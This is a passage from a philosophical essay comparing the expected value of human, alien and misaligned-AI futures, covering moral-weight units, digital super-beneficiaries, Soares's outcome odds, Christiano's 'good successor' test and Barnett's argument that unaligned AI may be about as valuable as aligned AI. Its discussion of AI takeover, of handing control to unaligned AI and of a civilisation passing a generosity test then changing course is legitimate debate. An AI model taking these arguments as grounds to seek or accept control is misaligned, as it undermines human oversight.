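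If a digital alien fits a thousand years of experience into one calendar year, it seems wrong to count only one year of happiness. Shulman and Bostrom therefore favour measuring by subjective time. This could change the totals enormously. A species whose experiences were a tenth as intense as ours but ran a thousand times as fast would have a hundred times our welfare per calendar year.

However, a mind that thinks faster might not have a longer experience. A minute feels longer at some times than at others, and Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* uses this to raise the possibility that small animals and digital minds live through far more subjective time than we do. To measure subjective time, Rethink Priorities used the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady to an animal, but its staff put only about a 40% chance on this roughly tracking the rate of experience even under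 ideal conditions. This test also couldn't be used on an alien without eyes.

Pleasures may differ in more than intensity and duration. Philip Trammell argues in *Experience size* (2024) that two equally intense pleasures can differ in size, and that the bigger one contains more welfare. Warmth over the whole body might be bigger in this sense than equally pleasant warmth in one hand. An alien that could feel warmth across a body the size of a lake might then have far more welfare than we do, even if no part of it felt better than a human hand does.

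### The two-envelopes problem

Faced with so many possible units, we might hope to average over them. Suppose we think an hour of an alien's happiness is equally likely to be worth a tenth of a human's or ten times as much. In human units its expected weight is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05

and so, given a choice, we should give the happy hour to the alien. But we can also start with the alien. A human's hour is then equally likely to be worth ten times as much as the alien's or a tenth as much, and its expected weight in alien units is also 5.05. Now we should give the hour to the human. Each species is worth five of the other.

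The two envelopes problem is named after a puzzle about two envelopes of money, one holding twice as much as the other. Whichever envelope you pick, a similar calculation favors swapping it for the other. Tomasik's version compares one human with two elephants, and whichever side you use as the unit of measurement, the other side's expected value is 1.25 times as large.

Writing out the amounts shows what has gone wrong:

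| | If the alien's hour is worth a tenth | If it is worth ten times as much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's hour, fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alien's hour, in human units | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Human's hour, in alien units | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| Alien's hour, fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When we change from human units to alien units, every number in the first column gets ten times bigger and every number in the second gets ten times smaller. The first possibility now counts a hundred times more relative to the second, even though we think it is just as likely as before. This happens because the size of the unit changes by a different amount in each column.

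The problem is easy to solve for money, because a pound is worth the same whatever the envelopes contain. If one envelope holds £1 and the other £10, and we have no idea which is which, each is worth £5.50 on average, so there's no reason to swap. Similarly, if happiness comes in real amounts, and we think one species gets 1 unit and the other 10 but don't know which, we should be indifferent between them.

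Tomasik accepts this when the uncertainty is factual and we have already decided what to measure, but he thinks the problem can't be solved when the uncertainty is moral. Suppose every organism counts equally under one theory and in proportion to its neurons under another. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by a thousand wouldn't change how it ranks our options, so we can't work out from the theories how to convert the units of one into the units of the other. Any average over them depends on an arbitrary choice of how to convert.

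### Repairs to the average

Shiller thinks we can use our own experience to fix the unit. We know how bad a pricked finger feels, whichever theory of neurons is right. Learning that chickens suffer more than we thought wouldn't make a migraine hurt any less. So human welfare stays at 1 in every theory, not being a subject of welfare stays at 0, and all the uncertainty is about the welfare of other species. On this view the first calculation was right, and an hour of an alien's happiness is worth 5.05 hours of ours.

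However, the aliens can do the same. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, also favours human units, but he imagines aliens who start from their own version of suffering, which he calls a-suffering. Humans and aliens could agree on almost all the facts and probabilities and still disagree about whom to help. Each side would give the other more weight than it gave itself, and they couldn't both be right about the ratio.

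St. Jules replies that the two sides have different evidence, because each knows what its own suffering is like but not the other's. That explains the disagreement, but it doesn't make the policy look sensible. A woman who had lost all memory of ever feeling anything, and was about to get her feelings back, would have no reason yet to favour either species, so she would accept a penny to help the human. She would also know that as soon as she felt something, whatever it turned out to be like, she would fix her unit to it and pay two pennies to help the alien instead, so she would be certain to lose a penny. No human starts out in her position, but an AI that had to judge between species might.

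Human units aren't completely stable even for humans. St. Jules points out that we may not know whether a particular pain matters more or less than a particular frustrated wish, and that if we fix the value of one and average over the possible values of the other, the same paradox arises within a single person.

Another fix is to stop averaging. Tomasik prefers a parliament of theories, like the one that voted on the ship. One faction would value the alien's hour at 0.1 and another at 10, and the two would bargain over resources. This helps someone who has to act, but it doesn't produce a value for r.

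Another method rescales each theory so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same in every theory. Take three options: a happy human hour, a happy alien hour, and an hour of paperclips worth 0. Under one theory, they score 1, 0.1 and 0. Under the other, they score 1, 10 and 0, which rescales to 0.1, 1 and 0. The human and alien hours then both average 0.55, and the paperclips average 0. The tie between human and alien seems right given how little we know. But the result depends on which options are included, since adding a much better one would shrink the differences between the others.

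None of this affects the ranking of one happy species against paperclips, because any positive amount of happiness is more than none. It does affect the ranking of the universe where octopuses farm shrimp. If a shrimp unit is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 20 octopus units, its expected value is 10.05 octopus units, and the paperclip universe ranks higher. If we use shrimp units instead, an octopus unit is worth either 10 or 0.05, which averages 5.025, and the octopus universe comes out much better.

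### How many minds are there?

The ship could carry a computer instead of embryos, and the computer could run ten billion copies of one very happy mind, all thinking the same thoughts at the same moment. This universe might contain ten billion happy lives or only one.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though neither could tell itself apart from the other. Denying this has the ugly consequence that copying a brain in agony any number of times would do no harm, provided the copies stayed identical.

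Bostrom argues that some computers that use unreliable parts, or do varying amounts of their work in parallel, would contain a fractional number of identical experiences. If he is right, the value of a digital civilisation could depend on details of its hardware that its inhabitants would never notice.

Even if each copy has its own experience, someone could doubt that the extra ones add value. Schwitzgebel imagines a universe that runs its whole history and then repeats it exactly. If one run is worth x, two runs could be worth:

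- x, because repetition adds nothing
- 2x, because each run counts in full
- something between x and 2x, because later runs add less
- less than x, because repetition spoils what was unique

Schwitzgebel concludes that repeating a pleasant experience adds value, though perhaps less each time. He imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims around a ring-shaped pool, having exactly the same pleasant experiences on every lap. If we stopped it to explain the situation, it wouldn't agree that another lap was pointless. We value some things for being rare, and a billion *Mona Lisas* wouldn't each be precious, but Schwitzgebel suspects that valuing rarity may only be a habit of people who buy and sell things.

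The total value of repeated experiences depends on how quickly the value of each repetition falls. If each lap the fish swims is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first lap. If the second lap is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that ten billion laps are worth less than 24 times the first. Under the first formula, ten billion copies would be worth hardly more than five. Under the second, they would be worth about ten times as much as five, still almost nothing compared with counting each copy in full.

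The goldfish, like the woman who forgot every breakfast, makes it hard to believe that repetition adds nothing. It is less clear that a lap should be worth less because of an earlier one the fish can't remember, or that a copy should be worth less because of others it doesn't know about. If ten billion copies were in agony, hardly anyone would say that the last billion barely mattered.

A hive mind raises the opposite problem, because one subject might replace many. In a comment on *Why might one value animals far less than humans*, Carl Shulman imagines a billion humans who gradually join their brains until they act as a single organism. If we count subjects, the total falls from a billion to one, although the original thinking and feeling may all still be going on. Shulman guesses that the collective mind would have at least the same order of moral weight as the billion people. His guess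 is more plausible than counting subjects, but it means we can't give every subject the same range.

We could also count the subjects within each brain. Your brain would presumably still be conscious without any one of its neurons, so someone might claim that it contains billions of overlapping subjects. St. Jules warns that if we counted every connected group of neurons, the number of subjects could grow exponentially with brain size, and one whale might matter more than all living humans. He finds this absurd and doesn't think such overlapping systems should count separately.

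Suppose a civilisation runs one AI model on a million machines, which together sustain a thousand lasting characters, each with its own memories and friends. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* notes that the number of digital minds depends on where we locate the moral patient. Here there could be one mind if we count the model, a thousand if we count the characters, or a million if we count the machines. A hedonist would care about how much is felt, not how many subjects we count. On a critical-level view, however, each extra subject adds value only if its welfare is above a set level, so the same total happiness could make the universe better or worse depending on how many subjects we divide it among.

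### Super-beneficiaries

The aliens might be much better than humans at turning matter into happiness. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a *super-beneficiary*. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss *super-patients*, whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests, but many philosophers doubt that any being could have this higher moral status.

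They describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare from the same resources. Some apply on almost any theory. Digital minds could be cheap to run and quick to copy, and they wouldn't need houses or medicine. Others depend on the theory:

- For a hedonist, designers could leave out boredom and most pain, and might create pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce.
- For a desire theorist, they could create minds that are very easy to please, such as one whose great wish is for there to be at least fourteen stars.
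- For an objective-list theorist, they could create minds with deeper friendships and more knowledge than we can manage.

They also argue that it would be a strange coincidence if human size were the best size for a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, the most efficient population is a vast number of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the most efficient population is a few giant ones. Human-sized minds are the most efficient only if welfare happens to grow faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly beyond it.

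These advantages multiply. If the same energy can support ten digital aliens for every human, and each lives a hundred times faster and feels twice as good, their universe has 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000 times as much welfare. With r at 2,000, a hedonist who adds up welfare would have to say that the human-guided universe, rather than the aliens' universe, wastes nearly all the possible welfare.

Yet humans could also fill their universe with such minds if they decided after long reflection that these were worth creating. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of the resources and humans get 0.01%. For a totalist, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom also think it might be over 90% as good from an ordinary human point of view, because even a ten-thousandth of such a future would be astronomically rich.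 If humans adopted this compromise, r could be at most about 1.0001. The aliens' universe would be much better only if humans used most of their own universe's resources for less efficient lives.

David Mathers objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that the original paper conflates the possibility that one digital being might benefit more than any human could with the possibility that a huge number of ordinary digital beings might collectively outweigh humans. The difference matters a great deal if one human and one machine both need the last battery, but less when we compare whole universes, because a total happiness of 400 billion is the same whether it belongs to one being or to ten billion.

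Efficient minds could also make the universe worse. A mind capable of enormous pleasure might also be capable of enormous pain, and a fast one could suffer for a thousand subjective years before anybody noticed. If one alien in ten billion was miserable and had a hundred billion times the emotional range of the others, its suffering could cancel the happiness of all the rest. The claim that the alien universe is better than nothing therefore becomes less secure as the possible emotional range of minds gets wider.

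### What happens to humans

Many people will take these results as evidence that the arithmetic has gone wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show that we don't need imaginary aliens to reach them. Suppose our concern for a being should be proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of ours. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count as much as

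10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³

humans. That is more than a thousand times the number of people alive, and looking after insects might then be our highest priority.

Some philosophers accept part of this. Jeff Sebo calls one version the *rebugnant conclusion*: if a population of ants would have more total pleasure than a population of humans, we should bring about the ants, all else equal. He accepts it in principle but gives practical reasons not to act on it yet, such as doubts about whether insects' lives are good overall. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that these philosophers back away from the conclusion too soon. They imagine a visitor from space who has our science and our range of moral views but no loyalty to our species, and see no clear reason why the visitor would put humans first.

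If rationality or emotional depth puts humans in a class above every other animal, a being with more of those qualities might belong in a class above us. It would be suspiciously convenient if there were only one threshold and humans were just above it.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that these principles would make humans a much lower priority, but they disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, and the other would rather change any principle that implies this. Both responses are reasonable, but the second requires deciding which principle to change. A rule against sacrificing a human to increase total happiness would limit what we may do without changing how we rank universes. If we instead deny that the happiness of different beings adds up at all, it becomes hard to say whether a civilisation with nine billion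 happy members and one billion wretched ones is good or bad.

### If some welfare has no common unit

Perhaps we can't find the right value of *m* because there isn't one. Shiller asks how many euros are equal to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, a question that makes no sense. He also asks whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess, which makes sense but may have no exact answer. Shiller doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion himself, because he thinks theories that share enough of their reasoning can use a common scale. St. Jules suspects there is no precise fact even about how much worse one of his own past pains was than another.

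Comparing a human's happiness with an alien's could be like comparing skill at Scrabble with skill at chess. Some comparisons would still be easy. A world champion at one game is better than a beginner at the other, and an alien's whole happy life is surely worth more than the mild pleasure a human gets from scratching an itch. Suppose every value of *m* from 0.1 to 10 is equally acceptable, and one universe is better than another only if it comes out ahead at every one of those values. With 400 billion units on each side, the aliens' universe is then neither better nor worse than the human-guided one, nor exactly as good. It is still better than the universe of paperclips, because 400 billion times any of those values is more than zero.

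The same rule can also be applied to the octopuses and their farmed shrimp. If the acceptable weights for a shrimp unit run from a hundredth of an octopus unit to a hundred octopus units, some weights put the total above zero and others put it far below. Their universe would then be neither better nor worse than the paperclips. If the octopuses closed the farms, so that the billion wretched shrimp no longer existed, every acceptable weight would put their universe above the paperclips.

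## How much value alien and AI futures are likely to contain

So far, we have assumed that the aliens are happy. A survivor who found a real ship wouldn't know this. The aliens on board might be Babyeaters, or they might feel nothing, and the machine on Earth might be making something better than paperclips. To compare futures under this uncertainty, we need their *expected values*. We calculate a future's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

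### Soares's odds

Soares has made rough guesses at the probabilities, with help from Rob Bensinger. They sort futures into seven groups, from best to worst:

- Strong Utopia has at least 95% of the possible value.
- Weak Utopia has less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans.
- Pretty Good is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
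- Conscious Meh is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of experience.
- Unconscious Meh is the same with little or no experience. The paperclip universe belongs here.
- Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

If humans never built superintelligence but kept control of their part of the universe, Soares would give the first six groups odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1, and Strong Dystopia almost no chance. However, he gives humans only a 20% chance of keeping control. He gives a 50% chance to evolved aliens taking over and 30% to an AI that aliens had built and lost control of. His combined odds, after rounding, are 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1.

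We can work backwards from these to rough odds for evolved aliens who have superintelligence. Soares expects a misaligned AI to produce a wasteland of molecular squiggles, so suppose that its future is always Unconscious Meh. The combined odds give Pretty Good 7 parts in 33, or about 21%. If *a* is the chance that an alien future is Pretty Good, then

0.2 × 3% + 0.5 × a + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 21%

and *a* is about 41%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the aliens' column below.

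| Outcome | Humans without superintelligence, in control | The same humans, takeovers included | Evolved aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Weak Utopia | 68% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Pretty Good | 3% | 21% | 41% | 0% |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | 15% | 28% | 0% |
| Unconscious Meh | 7% | 42% | 22% | 100% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0% |
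| Strong Dystopia | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | 0% |

Soares calls his numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and rounding alone could shift the aliens' figures by a few points.

### What the outcomes are worth

To turn these odds into an expected value, we have to decide how much better one group is than another. The next table uses three scales, each with an empty universe at 0 and Strong Utopia at 1. Ordinary happy lives are worth a sizable fraction of the best possible ones on the easygoing scale, but only a thousandth on the fussy scale. The third scale is for someone who is otherwise easygoing but thinks misery is far worse than happiness is good.

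| | Easygoing | Fussy | Suffering-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Pretty Good | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Conscious Meh | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Unconscious Meh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak Dystopia | −0.4 | −0.001 | −10 |
| **Expected value, humans in control** | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| **Expected value, aliens** | 0.20 | 0.013 | −0.37 |
| **Expected value, misaligned AI** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

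Strong Utopia is close to the human-guided universe, so the aliens' expected value is roughly an average of *r*. With the same probabilities, that value can be a fifth, about a hundredth, or negative, depending on the scale. On the first two scales, the survivor should switch off the factory. On the third, suffering-averse scale, the paperclips are better, and they would still be better if Weak Dystopia were worth only −4.

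Soares suspects that aliens would lose orders of magnitude of value compared with humans who lacked superintelligence. But on the easygoing scale, the aliens score more than a quarter as much as the humans. On the fussy scale, they score about a sixteenth as much, and most of that comes from their 1% chance of a Strong Utopia, which could easily be a rounding error. Without that chance, they score about a sixtieth as much. So his suspicion fits his odds only if ordinary happy lives are worth very little compared with the best ones.

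Small probabilities are also a problem at the bottom of the table. Soares uses "near 0%" to mean less than 0.5%. If a Strong Dystopia were worth −100, a 0.4% chance of one would lower the expected value by 0.4, enough to cancel all the value the aliens have on the easygoing scale.

For a hedonist, the value of the Pretty Good futures also depends on how many of them contain any experience. Soares guesses that the most common kind of advanced alien feels nothing but has wonderful goals. If none of the aliens in the Pretty Good group were conscious, a hedonist would score that group at 0, and the easygoing total would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04.

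### Why evolution might do better than training

Soares expects aliens to do better than misaligned AI because aliens, like us, evolved. An evolved creature probably has to grow its brain from a small set of genes, and its ancestors probably had to get along in groups. Evolution rewarded those ancestors for leaving descendants over many generations, whereas AI developers reward whatever makes a system clever soonest. Soares thinks aliens' goals are more likely than a misaligned AI's to overlap with ours, even if no alien shares ours exactly.

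He doesn't think developers could get the same result by putting AIs in a large artificial environment and rewarding the ones that reproduce. The AIs would still be built very differently from animals, and the environment would differ from nature in ways nobody had noticed.

Overlap with human concerns also makes the aliens riskier. A species that evolved consciousness is likely to have goals that involve experience, and pursuing them can make experience wonderful or dreadful. The Babyeaters care deeply about children, which is why their universe is so horrible. An AI indifferent to experience has no reason to aim for either extreme, although its workers might still suffer by accident. Soares guesses that the overlap makes alien futures better on average, but admits that it could make them worse.

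### How common consciousness is

Soares gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are sentient, and sees a one-in-four chance that his thinking on the subject contains huge mistakes. He is more pessimistic about AI. He is 90% confident that if someone built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

He doesn't mean that one in a hundred such machines would have feelings. He thinks almost none would, but that he might be wrong about this. Even if every superintelligence were conscious in the 10% of cases where he is wrong, the chance for any one of them would be at most

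0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

and almost all of that comes from the possibility that his theory is mistaken. If every conscious machine went on to create a Pretty Good future, the AI's expected value on the easygoing scale would rise from 0 to about 0.04.

Soares uses an analogy to explain why clever behaviour is weak evidence of feeling. In it, what matters morally is silently saying "I sneezed" after a sneeze, as you and all your friends do. If you saw a dog sneeze, you would be wrong to conclude that it must have said the words too, because dogs and people sneeze for reasons unrelated to the words. Soares suspects that consciousness is a similar extra, which our ancestors acquired through an accident of evolution and which other intelligent species may lack.

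Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more hopeful argument in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, concluding that consciousness probably doesn't depend on our particular biology. They assume that many species with sophisticated behaviour have evolved in the observable universe, and that they are made of many different materials. It would be suspicious, they argue, if only we, or only we and the few species made of the same stuff, had experiences, just as it would be suspicious if we happened to live at the centre of the universe.

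This suggests that crystalline aliens could be conscious, but Soares has a slightly different worry. He doubts that other minds are organised in the right way, whatever they are made of. A broader version of the principle would count against him too, since it would be odd if most advanced species were unconscious and we were among the few exceptions. But everyone who wonders how common consciousness is must already have it, so our being conscious doesn't show that most advanced species are, just as our living on a planet with oceans doesn't show that most planets have them. It is also unclear whether the argument extends to AI. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether we can generalise from strange organisms to computer chips.

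In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) points out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If both humans and octopuses are conscious, consciousness has probably evolved more than once, which makes it look less like a fluke. Barnett adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI could process information the same way.

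Rohin, an alignment researcher who replied to Barnett, accepts this for evolved creatures but not for machines. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. In the usual kind of AI training, a separate procedure scores the system's behaviour and then adjusts its internal settings. The system never receives the score while it is thinking, so it is hard to see how the score could feel like anything to it. Rohin gives an explanation of this kind only about a 20% chance of being right, and says the number is made up.

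Expert opinion falls between Soares and Barnett. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of 67 experts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030, and a 65% chance that they will exist by 2100. The philosopher Grace Helton writes in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026) that few theorists seriously propose that current language models are conscious.

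These forecasts contradict Soares less than they seem to, because they would come true if one laboratory deliberately built a conscious machine, even if all other machines felt nothing. The respondents also disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, so someone who accepted all their probabilities still wouldn't know whether a universe full of such minds would have positive value.

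### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is more open than Soares to the idea that an unaligned AI could use the universe well. In 2018 he called an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If only value matters, an AI passes the test when

V(successor) > 0.9 × V(aligned AI) + 0.1 × V(extinction)

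If extinction is worth 0, the successor has to be at least 90% as good as an aligned AI. The average alien species would fall far short of that on both the easygoing and the fussy scale.

Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value that we lose by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that one unaligned AI in four is as good as an aligned one and the rest are worthless, in which case a quarter of them would pass his test for a good successor. It could also mean that each is worth a quarter as much as an aligned one, in which case none would pass. Christiano thinks some good successors probably exist, which makes it important to find out which AIs they are.

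Christiano warns against confusing an AI that matters morally with an AI whose preferences are good. It would be wrong to torture a deposed tyrant, because he can suffer, but that is no reason to give him another country to rule. Similarly, an AI might deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxy with worthless things. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) also separates these concerns, and argues that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more to the value of the far future than its own experiences do, because it will use the resources of space to satisfy those preferences.

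Christiano thinks comparing AIs to companies is as accurate as comparing them to our children. People who think of AIs as our children find it natural to wish them well whatever they do, and we might imagine these children spreading through space and making their own strange art. But we could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo expanding instead and maximising something like profit. He also worries that companies will learn to make AIs that seem very sympathetic, because a PepsiCo that was better than humans at seeming human could make anyone who doubted it look like a monster.

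### The golden rule and the interstellar shuffle

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth harming the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit, for much the same reason he would object to one country doing this to another. If aligning AI is very hard, we may be in a similar position toward an AI that nobody has built yet, since we have all the power only because we got here first. A good cosmic citizen might then hand control to a decent unaligned AI instead of gambling with everyone's future.

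Christiano develops this with a plan he admits is completely insane. We would simulate the evolution of life on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and get another from whoever was simulating it. He calls this an interstellar shuffle, and thinks it would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.

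But selfish civilisations would keep their own planets and accept new ones as well. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and handing over a planet only if it would do the same for others. This gives even a selfish civilisation a reason to be generous, because it might be taking the test inside someone else's simulation. That reason would disappear if a civilisation could look generous during the test and change its mind afterwards.

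How well this argument applies to real AIs depends on how closely they resemble evolved strangers. Christiano finds the golden rule extremely compelling if the AI comes from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. But a system that a company has trained to be useful is not a species that might have been in our place. He treats a good successor as plan B, and thinks we should build an aligned AI if we can, even if we have found an unaligned one that is probably good, because an aligned AI would give us more time to decide.

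### Barnett's case for neutrality

Barnett thinks a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. Alignment makes AIs share human preferences, but an unaligned AI will satisfy its own preferences, and a total utilitarian doesn't mind whose preferences are satisfied. Alignment therefore matters to a total utilitarian only if it makes future beings more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings.

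Barnett also isn't persuaded that strange goals make a mind's satisfaction worthless. To separate strange goals from a lack of feeling, he imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get satisfaction from every clip. A paperclip is a silly thing to want, but so is a luxury watch, and we don't think that makes a man's pleasure in his new watch worthless.

Barnett also doubts that humans would fill the universe with happy minds if they stayed in control. Few people are total utilitarians, birth rates are falling around the world, and most of the other conscious creatures that humans bring into existence are raised for food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. In either future, many conscious minds might then exist only because they were useful for producing things, and it isn't obvious that human consumption would require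 more of them than alien consumption.

Barnett has in mind AIs that learn largely from human writing, so he expects them to pick up our ideas about what is valuable, unlike the paperclip maximiser. This reverses Soares's ranking, because aliens haven't learned from human writing. Barnett compares the default unaligned AI to an employee who doesn't share all the employer's goals but is docile and fits into the culture. He guesses that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was already more utilitarian than the average human in a meaningful sense.

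Rohin replied that this picture assumes developers have already put a lot of effort into making AIs behave well, and that he might agree with Barnett about such an AI. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "unaligned" means. Someone can think both that Barnett's disobedient employees would create a fairly good future and that Soares's squiggle maximisers would create a worthless one.

Barnett also admits that an AI can learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. A con artist, for example, has to understand trust very well to exploit it. Training on human books probably teaches an AI what we value, but it is weaker evidence that the AI will value the same things once it no longer needs our approval.

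### Value on purpose and value by accident

Ryan, another alignment researcher who replied to Barnett, thinks the comparison of shopping habits leaves out the main source of value. He expects nearly all value to come from people who are trying to create it, because an hour of computing can produce far more good when someone designs it for that purpose. Suppose 99% of computing goes to ordinary business and yields 1 unit of welfare per hour, while 1% goes to minds designed to have wonderful lives and yields 1,000 units per hour. For every 100 hours, business contributes 99 units and the wonderful lives contribute 1,000.

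On this view, it doesn't matter much that most humans aren't utilitarians. Suppose the people who hold 90% of the wealth care mainly about status, and spend their money on land on Earth or on owning the prettiest stars. The people who hold the other 10% could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply, because nobody else would want it much.

Barnett replied that an AI that gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons adds as much to the total as one that creates the same pleasure for someone else. He is right, but selfish beings have no reason to create more beings. Ten billion people enjoying themselves would be a tiny fraction of the population the universe could support.

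Ryan thinks human control would fall far short of ideal. By his own standards, he expects the future to achieve 5% to 20% of the best possible value if other humans decide what to do with the universe, and 1% to 5% if unaligned AIs do. These ranges imply that an AI future could be anywhere from a twentieth as good as a human one to equally good. He therefore favours human control, but he rates AI futures much more highly than Soares does.

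Rohin used a simple model to show why a utilitarian should be nervous about changing who is in charge. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, with equal influence. Utilitarianism is one of the thousand, so an aligned AI gives it a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws some number S of the million at random. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets 1/S of the influence, so its expected weight is

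(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1/1,000,000

which is a thousand times less.

The model is persuasive only if the AI's values are a random draw. If training on human writing gave the AI's values a 20% chance of including utilitarianism, with a weight of 1/100 when they did, the expected weight would be 1/500, twice what humans give it. Barnett thinks something like this is plausible because "create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious mind might hit on. He also points out that each human generation forms its values anew, and that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Rohin answered that future humans will at least share our capacity for pleasure, pain and empathy, which an AI might lack entirely and which probably helps explain why anyone becomes a utilitarian.

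Another reader, Caleb, thought that even a totalist who considered the two futures equally good should prefer alignment, because we could still create strange AIs if we later learned that they would make better use of the stars. Barnett objected that waiting isn't neutral, since the people now alive would die and leave the decision to a new generation with different values. That matters a great deal to the people who would die, but the new generation wouldn't necessarily choose worse.

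Even if paperclip makers were conscious, they might not be happy. One reader suggested that an AI civilisation would spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. An intelligent mind may not need pain to avoid danger, but fear and stress could still be useful. If every paperclip brought a second of satisfaction after an hour of dread, a universe of conscious paperclip makers would be much worse than one in which nobody felt anything.

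### Whether an AI's universe would be sterile

In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano complained that Soares was arguing against a weak version of what critics such as Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton believe. He summarized their view as being that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that it would be better for humans if humans got their way, but that we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices or keep AIs as slaves forever to ensure this. He added that, in their view, we have benefited from ancestors who let their descendants' values change, often because they had no choice.

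These critics think the paperclip example makes their view look foolish because it relies on the assumption that whatever an AI makes will be sterile. Few people feel obliged to respect the wishes of an AI that fills every planet with the same object. More people would hesitate to call an AI's projects worthless if they were as rich and peculiar as a foreign culture's.

The complaint is fair if the paperclips are meant as a forecast, because we can't learn how likely an AI is to make something pointless from an example that assumes it does. But variety alone wouldn't make the AI's future valuable. Soares's example of galaxies filled with puppet shows that have no audience illustrates this. A hedonist would see much value in the AI's projects only if they involved a great many minds that enjoy their lives.

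In 2018, Christiano thought an AI might want some kind of object that happened to be conscious and have valuable experiences, but that the amount of value would probably still be negligible, because nobody would be trying to increase it. Suppose an AI covers the galaxy with machinery, and the only conscious parts are some contented supervisors that use a millionth of the energy. If humans would have used all the energy for equally good lives, the AI's universe is worth a millionth as much as theirs. The supervisors would make it only slightly better than a universe of paperclips.

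## What a paperclip maximiser would take from other civilisations

Alien civilisations and a paperclip maximiser may compete for the same stars. If humanity dies without leaving an expanding machine behind, for example in a plague, the stars around us stay free, and another civilisation might settle them in a billion years. If humanity dies by building a maximiser that spreads through space, later arrivals will find only paperclips. Everyone on Earth dies either way, but the takeover can be worse because it also deprives others of the space they would have used. The survivor of the plague could therefore have a reason to switch off the factory even if no ship were on its way.

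### Civilisations that expand

How much other civilisations would lose depends on whether they exist and how soon they would get here. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate both from when humans appeared. It calls civilisations *loud* if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they control, and *quiet* otherwise.

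The argument starts from a puzzle. Advanced life probably has to get through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one, and the evolution of complex cells another. If there are *n* hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to

Tⁿ

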